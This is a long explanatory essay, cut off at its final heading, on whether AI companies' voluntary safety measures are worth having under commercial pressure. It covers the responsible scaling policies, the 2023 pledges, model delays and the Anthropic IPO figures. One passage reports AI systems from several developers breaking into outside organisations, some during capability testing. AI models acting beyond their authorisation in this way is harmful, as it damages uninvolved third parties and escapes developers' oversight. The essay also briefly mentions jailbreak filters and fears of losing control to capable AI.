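# Can voluntary safety measures by AI companies be worth having when profit pulls the other way?

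## Voluntary measures, binding rules and the commercial pressures on AI companies

The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models take many safety steps that no law requires. They test models for dangerous abilities, publish policies on how they will handle those abilities, and occasionally hold a model back. But they earn their money by releasing new models, and they compete with other companies that do the same. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much a safety step is worth when the company that takes it can drop it.

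Suppose a company has finished training a model, but its tool for catching misuse is not ready, and a rival plans to release a comparable model within weeks. If no law covers the matter, the company alone decides whether to wait and risk losing customers, or release the model now and finish the tool later.

Two leading developers delayed models for safety reasons in the autumn of 2026. In September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI still had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that it had postponed the launch of some models while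 it improved its tools for detecting improper use, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. It also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" in an essay that Scripps News summarised in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Both companies remain free to decide differently next time.

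### From a company's own policy to a rule written by the state

A voluntary measure is a safety step, policy or pledge that a company adopts without being legally required to. A binding rule is a requirement that a public authority or court can enforce with a penalty. Under self-regulation, companies set and police their own rules, individually or as an industry. A company can take voluntary measures without wanting self-regulation. For example, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in the same essay in which he called for legislation, and that his proposal would let regulators block a release, or even a training run inside the company, if they judged the risk unacceptable.

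Safety measures range from purely voluntary to fully binding. A company's own policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), is at the voluntary end. The RSP is a safety framework, meaning a published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic can rewrite it, as it did in February 2026.

On 21 July 2023 seven companies promised the White House, among other things, to have testers attack their models in search of faults (red-teaming) and to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies did not say how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, an omission that matters a good deal for the case above. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary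 Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary pledges carry no penalty for non-compliance and that this one had no monitoring mechanism. They also see advantages in voluntary pledges, because companies can try different ways of meeting a goal and can aim at something other than keeping their legal risk low.

The next kind of measure is the industry standard, a practice that most companies in a field share. Five days after the White House pledge, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, partly to identify good practice. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often judge whether a company was negligent by looking at what similar companies do. So if most developers voluntarily adopt a safeguard, a court may later hold its absence against a developer that left it out.

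A law can make a company's promises enforceable. The company still writes its own safety policy, but the law requires it to publish the policy and follow it, and an authority can fine it for a breach. The threat of a fine discourages the company from breaking its promises, but also gives it a reason to promise less, unless the law sets a minimum.

At the mandatory end of the range, the state writes the rule itself, as the European Union did with its AI Act. Wang and colleagues also count President Biden's executive order on AI as mandatory, but the government later rescinded it, while the voluntary pledges of 2023 stayed in place. So although a binding rule is backed by a penalty, it may not stay in force for long.

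The main voluntary instruments so far are these:

- July 2023: the White House commitments, from seven companies at first, with eight more in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.
- September 2023: Anthropic's first RSP.
- May 2024: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the AI summit in Seoul.
- February 2025: new safety frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 around the Paris AI Action Summit, and an updated one from Google DeepMind.
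- September 2026: the White House accord, in which Anthropic and several other leading companies agreed with President Trump to police their own models.

### What pulls towards speed

The revenue at stake has grown very quickly. The figures below come from Anthropic's IPO prospectus, as reported by Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The two figures for 2026 count as unaudited because US rules require an auditor's opinion on the annual accounts in a prospectus but not on the interim ones.

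| Anthropic | Revenue | Operating loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | audited |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | audited |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | audited |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million | unaudited |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million | unaudited |

(Headlines about a loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 refer to the net loss. Most of that was an accounting charge, which arose because Anthropic's own valuation had gone up.)

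OpenAI has not sold shares to the public, and the figures for it are less reliable because they are all unaudited forecasts or press figures. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, and that its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion. OpenAI also said that its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter, but an annualised figure projects a short period's sales over a full year and is not revenue already earned.

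Growth affects safety because it depends on releasing new models. Anthropic said in a draft of its prospectus that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them is inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). The company has also committed much of its future revenue in advance. The Tech Portal puts its commitments to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Four quarters of revenue at the level of the third quarter of 2026 would total about $68 billion. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so a late model would not bankrupt it, but its plans depend on sales continuing to grow.

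Safeguards can also cost revenue more directly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the first nine months' revenue, and better misuse detection would have cut off some of it sooner. Safety work also draws on the same budget as everything else. Wang and Soni report that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, and that the company described the returns on its safety spending as unclear.

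Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The market valued it at about $2 trillion that day, and Scripps News put its value at around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. OpenAI is having a harder time. Exame reports that it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more in September, but was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion in December, and that it had moved its share offering from 2026 to the first half of 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called September an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). A company that still has to raise money needs to show growth, which is harder if it shelves a model.

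On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company's structure gives the promise some backing. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, so ordinary shareholders cannot order a release. They can still sell their shares, which lowers the price at which the company can raise more money. In the first test of this pressure, however, Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its November delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have welcomed the caution or thought six weeks too short to matter, and one day's trading can't show which.

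Staff own shares as well. Dina (2026) reported in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* that Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. Most existing holders must keep the bulk of theirs for up to 180 days. The people who design a safeguard or argue for a delay therefore have much of their wealth tied to the share price for months after trading begins. Nobody has shown that this incentive changed a particular decision, and an employee who expects a serious accident to ruin the company has a financial reason to speak up.

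Companies also fear being overtaken. Amodei called six weeks substantial in this industry. According to Mathur's summary of his essay, a few months often separate the leading US companies, and six to twelve months generally separate US models from Chinese ones. A company that believes its rivals will go ahead regardless may conclude that its own restraint does the world little good. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down on its own, and that it expected to lose to rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic did slow down on its own a month later, though only by six weeks. Its conduct in September was less encouraging, since it released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei had published an essay calling for a slower pace.

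The last of these pressures comes from externalities, which are harms that fall on people other than those whose decisions cause them. A company that counts only its own costs will spend too little on preventing such harms. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026. OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's decisions. Anthropic's systems broke into three organisations, Google's into three companies, and Meta's into one. Several of these intrusions happened while the developers, or firms working for them, were testing the models' capabilities. Google disclosed its May intrusions in September, after the Wall Street Journal had made enquiries, so the outsiders who are harmed may also be late to hear of it. The gap between a company's own losses and the harm to others is wider in a catastrophe, because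 shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, however many other people are hurt.

### What pulls towards safety

Customers put the most immediate pressure on AI companies to make their models safe. Anthropic charges mostly by use, so an unhappy buyer can cut its spending without waiting for a contract to end. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the company warned that large customers could reduce their spending or leave. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that it too now earns most of its revenue from businesses, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Businesses have good reason to avoid a model that leaks their data or wrecks their systems. They have much less reason to care whether it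 helps a stranger attack someone else, and they also want the newest model. Their pressure is therefore strongest for failures that hurt the buyer, and it leaves most of the harm to other people unaddressed.

Staff can push for caution as well as against it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that many employees had joined for its safety mission and might leave if they felt the company was not living up to it. Skilled researchers are scarce and rivals would hire them, so losing them would hurt the company commercially. This pressure works best at a company that used its safety mission to recruit staff.

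Reputation is harder to weigh because companies share it. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careful company therefore has reason to want its rivals to be careful and to share what it knows about safeguards with them. But it gets only part of the benefit of its own care, since a competitor's accident can damage its reputation too. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic predicts that the market "will reward" safe systems, but also admits that returns on safety are unclear.

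Liability makes those who harm others bear some of the loss. Wildeford's example is a political consultant who used an AI copy of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in a primary election. Regulators relied on a 1991 telephone law and fined the consultant $6 million and the company that carried the calls $1 million. Neither had made the voice model. A developer might be liable for building a model carelessly or without reasonable safeguards, but few cases support this legal argument. Moran (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Lawsuits can be very expensive. Anthropic settled the Bartz case for $1.5 billion, about a third of its 2025 revenue. But that case was about copyright, where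 the injured parties were easy to find and the harm had already happened.

The threat of regulation also gives companies a reason to act. The companies that signed the White House commitments said they would follow them until rules on the same issues came into force, and the administration at the time promised "decisive action" of its own. A company that expects regulation may take a safety step partly to head off a stricter rule or to influence what the rule contains. Wildeford thinks this implicit threat gives voluntary commitments much of their force, provided that governments and the public keep paying attention. If officials lose interest, the incentive weakens even if the company's pledge doesn't change.

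## The case for scrutiny and binding constraints

Critics of voluntary measures doubt that customers, staff and lawsuits can restrain a company with this much to gain from moving quickly. They want outsiders to have a right to inspect AI companies, and rules that a regulator or a court can enforce. Two of these critics, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, served until November 2023 on the nonprofit board that governs OpenAI. Drawing on that experience, they argued in The Economist in 2024 that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves, and that government has to regulate them as it does other industries. The Center for AI Safety cited their article in *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, which called for binding law after the Seoul summit.

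Toner (2024) told the Senate in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* that serving on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Her experience carries some weight because the board could dismiss the chief executive, a power that no outside critic has. If directors with that power struggled to oversee the company's safety decisions, it is hard to see why a policy that management can rewrite would do better.

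### Why critics won't rely on a company's word

The argument starts with externalities, since a company that releases a model early collects the revenue while outsiders bear much of the danger. *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2024) is the transcript of a hearing where former insiders described how this happens. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, said the company had repeatedly put speed of release ahead of rigorous testing. Another witness, Helen Toner, gave two examples from press reports. Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the board meant to coordinate safety between it and OpenAI. OpenAI later launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it, and people inside the company worried that they had not been able to do all the safety work it had promised.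 Toner did not claim that either launch hurt anyone. She objected to companies limiting safety work to what fits before a launch date, rather than setting the date by when the work is done.

A cautious company also can't count on its rivals to wait. Senator Adam Schiff said in October 2026 that there was "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary safeguards to be enough, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

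A company can withdraw a voluntary promise once it becomes expensive. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said that as far as he could recall, AI companies that promise to take an expensive safety step later always "renege as soon as the bill comes due". He allowed one exception, Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind so he could sell it to Google with an ethics board. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects this and many other reactions to Anthropic's decision.

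Some voluntary safety commitments contain an escape clause. Campos (2023), in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, objected to what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company continue with a dangerous model because it thinks its rivals are more dangerous. He found the clause in a template for safety frameworks by ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models, and a weaker form of it in Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy. He argued that all leading developers could invoke the clause, since none considers itself the bad one.

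Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a company is keeping its promises. Without independent audits, Toner told the senators, lawmakers have to rely on what the companies say about themselves. According to Saunders, OpenAI said publicly that it took security seriously, but for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed its access controls and stolen GPT-4. Even a true statement can tell the public very little. When Senator Josh Hawley read out Altman's description of OpenAI's testing and asked whether it was accurate, Toner said it was a fair way to describe the company. But the description didn't specify how much testing is enough or who decides.

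Vague wording makes the problem worse. Campos noticed that Anthropic's first RSP called certain dangers "unlikely" without giving a number. "Unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a thousand, so if such a danger occurs, nobody, including an auditor with full access to the company, can tell whether the company managed the risk badly or was unlucky.

Meanwhile, the promise may persuade lawmakers and the public that somebody is dealing with the danger. This charge of false reassurance draws heavily on the record of social media companies. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), recalls that Meta began several self-governance schemes around 2018. She thinks they were meant mainly to forestall government scrutiny, and notes that jury trials have since revealed that Meta was concealing evidence of harm to children. Axios' *Capitol Hill eyes AI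 commitments skeptically* (2023) reported that when members of Congress proposed bills on political advertising, online privacy or content moderation, technology companies made new promises and the bills died. But Axios also blamed party disputes, uninterested congressional leaders and heavy lobbying, so it is unclear how many of the bills died because of the promises.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, made the same charge against Anthropic in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said the company and its staff had presented the RSP as firmer than it was. He believed they had used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider hard regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that he and his colleagues had made the commitments sound too ironclad and that this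 had played some part in recruitment. He disputed the charge about regulation, saying the aim had been to make such commitments easier to write into law.

The last part of the argument is that some harm cannot be undone. Governments usually regulate a technology after it has hurt people. L.A. Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) gives several American examples, including black lung disease in coal miners. Doctors had identified the disease by the mid-19th century, but the federal government did not regulate the coal dust that causes it until 1969. Campos observes that aviation became safer over decades, through one crash after another. Learning this way is terrible for the victims, but it works as long as people survive to write the next rule. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), Bourgon told senators that the regulatory approach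 of the last fifty years will not work for AI, because he expects humanity to lose control of its future to very capable systems. The companies share some of this fear. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

A reader who finds Bourgon's fear far-fetched can still accept the rest of the case. Khan's main example is harm to children and teenagers, which is serious but does not threaten human survival. Irreversibility is mainly a reason to have the rules in place before the first disaster.

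The critics differ on what those rules should be. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined many other organisations in asking the Senate for mandatory standards set by government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further. The Center for AI Safety suggested legal duties for the companies that make and rent out AI chips, because chips are scarce and easier to track than software. Khan would also consider breaking up the largest companies. Toner asked for less: compulsory disclosure, support for auditors, protection for whistleblowers, and a government ready to tighten oversight as models improve.

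### Insufficient, worthless or harmful

People on this side of the debate often move between three different claims about voluntary measures without noticing.

| Claim | What has to be true | What to do with the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary measures are insufficient | Serious risk remains after companies have done what they will do unprompted, and law could remove some of it | Keep it, and legislate |
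| They are worthless | The company would have acted the same way without the measure | Ignore it, and legislate |
| They are harmful | The measure leads lawmakers or the public to do less, and this costs more safety than the measure adds | Drop it or change how companies present it, and legislate |

Most of the critics argue only that voluntary measures are insufficient. The Center for AI Safety called RSPs useful as one layer of defence, though not worth most of the safety movement's political effort. Toner told the senators she wanted to commend many of the companies for taking good steps. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the White House pledge of 2023, says those who drafted it knew that pledges alone would not be enough, according to Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*. Supporters of RSPs have said the same. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*,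 a post by an advocate who helped refine the idea, says that good policies could reduce risk dramatically but cannot replace regulation. Many critics and many defenders therefore agree that voluntary measures are insufficient, but this is not an argument against keeping them.

Fewer people think voluntary measures are worthless, and some who sound as if they do hold a milder view. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, told the Senate that "voluntary self-regulation is a myth", but in the same statement he called the White House commitments a positive step. Yudkowsky comes closer, since he calls Anthropic's RSP empty. But his rule about companies that renege covers promises to do something expensive later, not safeguards a company has already built. To call those worthless, he would have to show that the company would have built them anyway. Mowshowitz is scathing about Anthropic's broken promises,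 but he thinks stated goals make a company substantially more likely to act, even if they do little to hold it once it has decided not to.

Campos makes the clearest case that voluntary measures can do harm. He expected responsible scaling policies to be "negative by default", because the name suggests that companies have the risk under control and can safely continue. Policymakers who couldn't judge the details might then write a weak framework into law. But most of the harm he describes comes from how companies present their policies. He proposed renaming them "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and opening each one with a warning that it should not serve as public policy, while keeping much of the technical work inside them. Even a useful measure can do harm on balance if it displaces a better law, and a later section covers the evidence on whether this happens.

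### What defenders of voluntary measures reply

Most people who reply to this case accept that profit distorts a company's judgement, but question whether law would do better. Governments are also under pressure to move fast. AP reports that President Trump regards the AI industry as critical to global competition and as an engine of the stock market, and has resisted anything that might hinder it. Schiff's collective action problem also applies to countries, so a national law would not remove it. Toner responded to the concern about international competition in 2024, saying that China was far from overtaking the United States and was already regulating its own AI industry. That may still be right, but the models have changed a great deal since then.

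Companies also have reasons not to break a voluntary promise. A reader's comment under the Center for AI Safety newsletter lists some of them: the company looks untrustworthy to staff and regulators, it may be liable for deceptive advertising or for misleading its shareholders, and large organisations find it hard to dismantle teams and procedures. The risk from shareholders matters more to Anthropic since it listed in November. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* adds that the FTC might punish companies that fail to honour the White House accord of September 2026. These penalties do much more to stop a company from breaking its word in secret than from announcing a weaker policy and then following it, as Anthropic did in February.

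Voluntary arrangements can also allow outside scrutiny. Under the September accord, the companies agreed to embed outside experts who can raise the alarm, which Sanger describes as an advance on the 2023 pledge. The Cato Institute welcomes letting companies choose their own auditors because it avoids the problems of government licensing. ARI sees that choice as the weakness, since such checks reach only as far as the companies allow.

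Any regulator would depend on what the companies know. Fortune (2026) published the argument that most expertise in frontier AI safety sits inside the companies, although groups such as METR and Apollo Research also have a good deal. A government that lacks expertise may borrow its rules from the industry. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. The bill would require outside evaluation and incident reports. But officials could block a model only through a federal judge, and only if they could foresee that it might soon kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or cause damage above $1 billion. The bill would also override some state laws, which the campaigners want to protect. It makes it hard to accept Khan's description of Amodei as someone who wants companies to police themselves, but it fits the complaint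 in the L.A. Times that AI companies welcome regulation when they have designed it. The government's lack of expertise is a good reason to begin with compulsory disclosure and audits, so that officials can learn what they need to know before they write more detailed rules.

The White House pledge of 2023 did not seem to give lawmakers false reassurance. Axios reported that Senators Markey, Blumenthal and Klobuchar all said publicly within days of the pledge that Congress still had to act. But Congress then passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI, so their scepticism made little practical difference.

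The objection that law is slow is harder to answer. Suleyman warned in *The AI power paradox* that AI's complexity and speed would make it almost impossible for governments to write relevant rules at a reasonable pace. In the United States, only California and New York have put enforceable duties on frontier companies, according to Just Security, and neither state's regulators can halt a release. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Toner responds that waiting only makes the delay longer. She is right, but if a single disaster could be irreversible, a law that arrives after it is useless. The fear of irreversible harm is therefore also a reason to want voluntary safeguards until a law exists.

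A law passed too hastily can fix the wrong measure in place. Thomas defends Anthropic's first RSP partly as an experiment that was easy to reverse. The company found it extremely hard to set precise danger thresholds years in advance, and it could change course because no law had adopted them. Thomas has an interest in that conclusion. Campos had no such stake and also feared that governments would copy a bad framework, though the two draw opposite lessons from that risk. A commenter on Campos's post thought that an imperfect law passed early would make better ones easier, since legislators would keep getting chances to revise it as AI became more important to the economy, but Campos expected dangerous models to arrive too soon for that.

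## The case for keeping voluntary risk reduction alongside scrutiny and law

Some people accept most of the critics' case and still want AI companies to reduce risk voluntarily. Joe Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic in November 2025 after almost seven years studying the dangers of AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future at 10% or more, said Anthropic might play a part in that, and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He joined because he also thought a company like Anthropic could make a catastrophe less likely. On this view, governments should regulate the companies and outsiders should watch them, but a useful safeguard is worth having even if the law doesn't require it yet.

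### Lowering a risk without making it low

The view rests on the claim that a measure can reduce a risk without making it low. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped devise responsible scaling policies, made this claim from the start. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), it predicted that widespread use of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe compared with business as usual, but that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain that risk.

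In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano, who helped refine the idea of such policies, guessed that a very good one, carried out well, might cut the risk tenfold, for example from a 10% chance of catastrophe to 1%. He agreed that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it imposed a 1% chance of extinction. His estimate assumed that companies would stop when their safeguards fell short. Anthropic no longer promises to do that, so the tenfold figure doesn't apply to its present policy. A smaller reduction would still be worth having if it cost little and did no harm elsewhere.

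The most detailed defence of this position comes from Holden Karnofsky, who has a large personal stake in it. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, developed the idea of RSPs with METR in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy. He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed in *We're not ready* (2023) that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, sixteen months before Anthropic listed, the host put the family's stake in the company at tens, possibly hundreds, of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern about his incentives legitimate and said people should check whether his arguments make sense rather than trust him.

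Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, suggested that extra care at some companies might not reduce the danger, because the most reckless of the leading companies could decide the outcome. Karnofsky answered that a careful company can persuade others to copy its safeguards. He also expected that if the companies with the best models and the most customers were fairly careful, their AI systems could help to detect and stop dangerous ones, much as the police contain crime without abolishing it. He admitted that this works only if the reckless companies are behind.

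Karnofsky counts biological weapons among the hardest cases, because an attack could do enormous harm and is difficult to defend against. This weakens his argument more than he acknowledges, since his favourite example of a successful voluntary measure is Anthropic's effort to stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. If Claude refuses to help someone, that person can try another company's model, so Anthropic's safeguard lowers the risk mainly while models without such protection are less capable.

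### What Karnofsky wants voluntary policies to do

Karnofsky set out his reasoning on the day in February 2026 that Anthropic published the new version of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he listed the three goals that he had in mind when he first promoted such policies:

- **Forcing functions.** If a company has said publicly that a certain model would be unsafe without certain protections, it will be embarrassed if the protections aren't ready, so it has a reason to start work on them early.
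- **A testbed for regulation.** Lawmakers will find it easier to require a safeguard if several large developers already use it or have agreed that it matters.
- **Shared knowledge.** Companies would have to link the results of their tests to specific dangers, which would help everyone to see whether AI systems were becoming dangerous and what might be done.

He says a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal. None of the three goals needs an unbreakable promise, because a company can be embarrassed about missing a target that it was free to change. This answers part of the critics' case, since a policy that a company can rewrite may still affect what the company does in the meantime. But Christiano counted a higher chance of a pause among the benefits of Anthropic's first policy, so the people who developed the idea wanted somewhat different things from it.

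Karnofsky aims to get the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He gives three reasons for taking that pain into account. Burdensome requirements with small benefits take up the time of the staff who care most about safety. People who find a rule unreasonable tend to follow its wording but ignore its purpose. And a requirement that seems excessive can turn the rest of the company against safety work in general.

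These reasons are plausible, though the formula suits a company with products to sell. It also overlooks safeguards that would badly hurt the company but may still benefit society overall, because much of the harm they prevent would fall on outsiders. The formula is a good way to choose what to ask companies to do voluntarily, but not to decide how much safety the public should insist on.

Karnofsky's model for this approach is a campaign in which advocates funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. Many agreed quickly, and Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that companies had kept perhaps half of the pledges or more. He thinks a law would have had better effects but been far harder to get. In his view, the campaign worked because the change cost the companies little and a few protesters could embarrass them. No law required the pledges,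 but outsiders demanded them and protested again when companies broke them. The example therefore supports voluntary measures under close scrutiny, but offers little support for leaving companies alone. Karnofsky also expects AI companies to be better at ignoring protesters than food companies were.

### How a voluntary measure can reduce risk

A public goal can help a company do work that no single team could finish. To make its models resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, a company needs engineers to build filters into the live product and keep them cheap to run. Others have to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters block and decide which customers get exemptions. Partners who sell the model on other platforms have to run the same filters. All of these people are busy, and some doubt that the danger is real.

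Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's RSP helped because everyone knew the company's leaders had publicly committed to the goal. An official responsible for the policy could press each department to do its part. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached its current level of jailbreak resistance without something like the RSP, though he is unsure whether the result justified all the effort.

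A badly chosen goal can have the opposite effect. Under the old RSP, people understood that more capable models would need protection against theft by governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this within about two years, short of a pause or something close to one. Staff had little idea where to begin, and they knew that declaring a model above the danger threshold might force the company to stop. Karnofsky felt great pressure to conclude that models were less capable, or safeguards further along, than they were. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, though an outsider would want evidence beyond his own account.

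Karnofsky concludes that a goal should be ambitious but achievable, just as a runner does better trying to beat a personal best than chasing the world record. So the new RSP includes a roadmap of safety projects that the company thinks it can complete. The company no longer threatens a delay if they are late. Karnofsky hopes that embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews will be enough to keep the projects on schedule, but he admits that this is an open question.

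Lawmakers benefit from seeing a safeguard in use before they require it. Wildeford, who mentions no ties to an AI company, gives the example of the US National Environmental Policy Act. Congress meant it to protect the environment, but its reviews can take more than four or five years and have held up clean energy projects. A voluntary trial can expose such problems while they are still easy to fix. Karnofsky adds that the policymakers he has dealt with care enormously about whether a measure would slow the industry down, and a company that already uses the measure can show them whether it does. He hoped that governments would treat voluntary practice as a minimum if they became serious about AI risk. If they didn't, it might be the best protection available. Common practice can also influence what a court considers reasonable care.

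Published risk assessments inform people inside and outside the company. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of stronger protections for more dangerous models, it wrote a report explaining why it thought they were good enough. Karnofsky worked on the report and found that gathering the information in one place revealed the weakest points. The report also affected later decisions. When somebody proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Publication also lets outside critics object to specific claims and compare one company's report with another's.

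Such reports can remain inconclusive for a long time. Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after research that included a large randomised trial, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects this uncertainty to last and doubts that governments will act on such evidence. That is a reason for companies to take precautions without waiting for proof, but also a reason not to expect the reports alone to have much political effect.

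### What only the developers can do

Outsiders can't test a model without access to it. Carlsmith lists useful things that companies at the frontier are unusually well placed to do. They can research how to make the newest models safe and share the results, demonstrate frightening behaviour in those models, and tell the public and officials what they have learned. They can also set an example for the industry and argue for suitable regulation or pauses. Others can argue for regulation too, but a company's warning about its own product may be more convincing.

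On 30 November 2026, Anthropic warned that Claude models it hadn't yet released had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, which are meant to protect private data for decades. Experts said the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The White House later said the recent discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The public had no access to these models, so the warning had to come from Anthropic or someone it had given access.

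Developers are also well placed to make safeguards cheaper. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that this is what excites him most about working at Anthropic. He can take an idea that sounds good, find the ways it fails in practice, and fix them until rivals could adopt it without falling behind. He compares this to solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal. If a safeguard becomes cheap enough, companies no longer have much of a financial reason to avoid it.

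Carlsmith distrusts any argument that depends on Anthropic doing the things on his list when they would seriously damage its business. His own argument is therefore strongest for research, testing and disclosure, which a company can afford. It gives much less reason to expect a company to abandon a profitable model.

Carlsmith also thinks that Anthropic does more good than harm, although it adds to the competition he fears and he is less sure of that judgement than he would like to be. His decision to join didn't depend on it, because he believes people can do good work even inside an institution that does harm on balance. Similarly, people who think the world would be better off without Anthropic can still want it to test its models carefully while it exists.

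### When a company deserves credit

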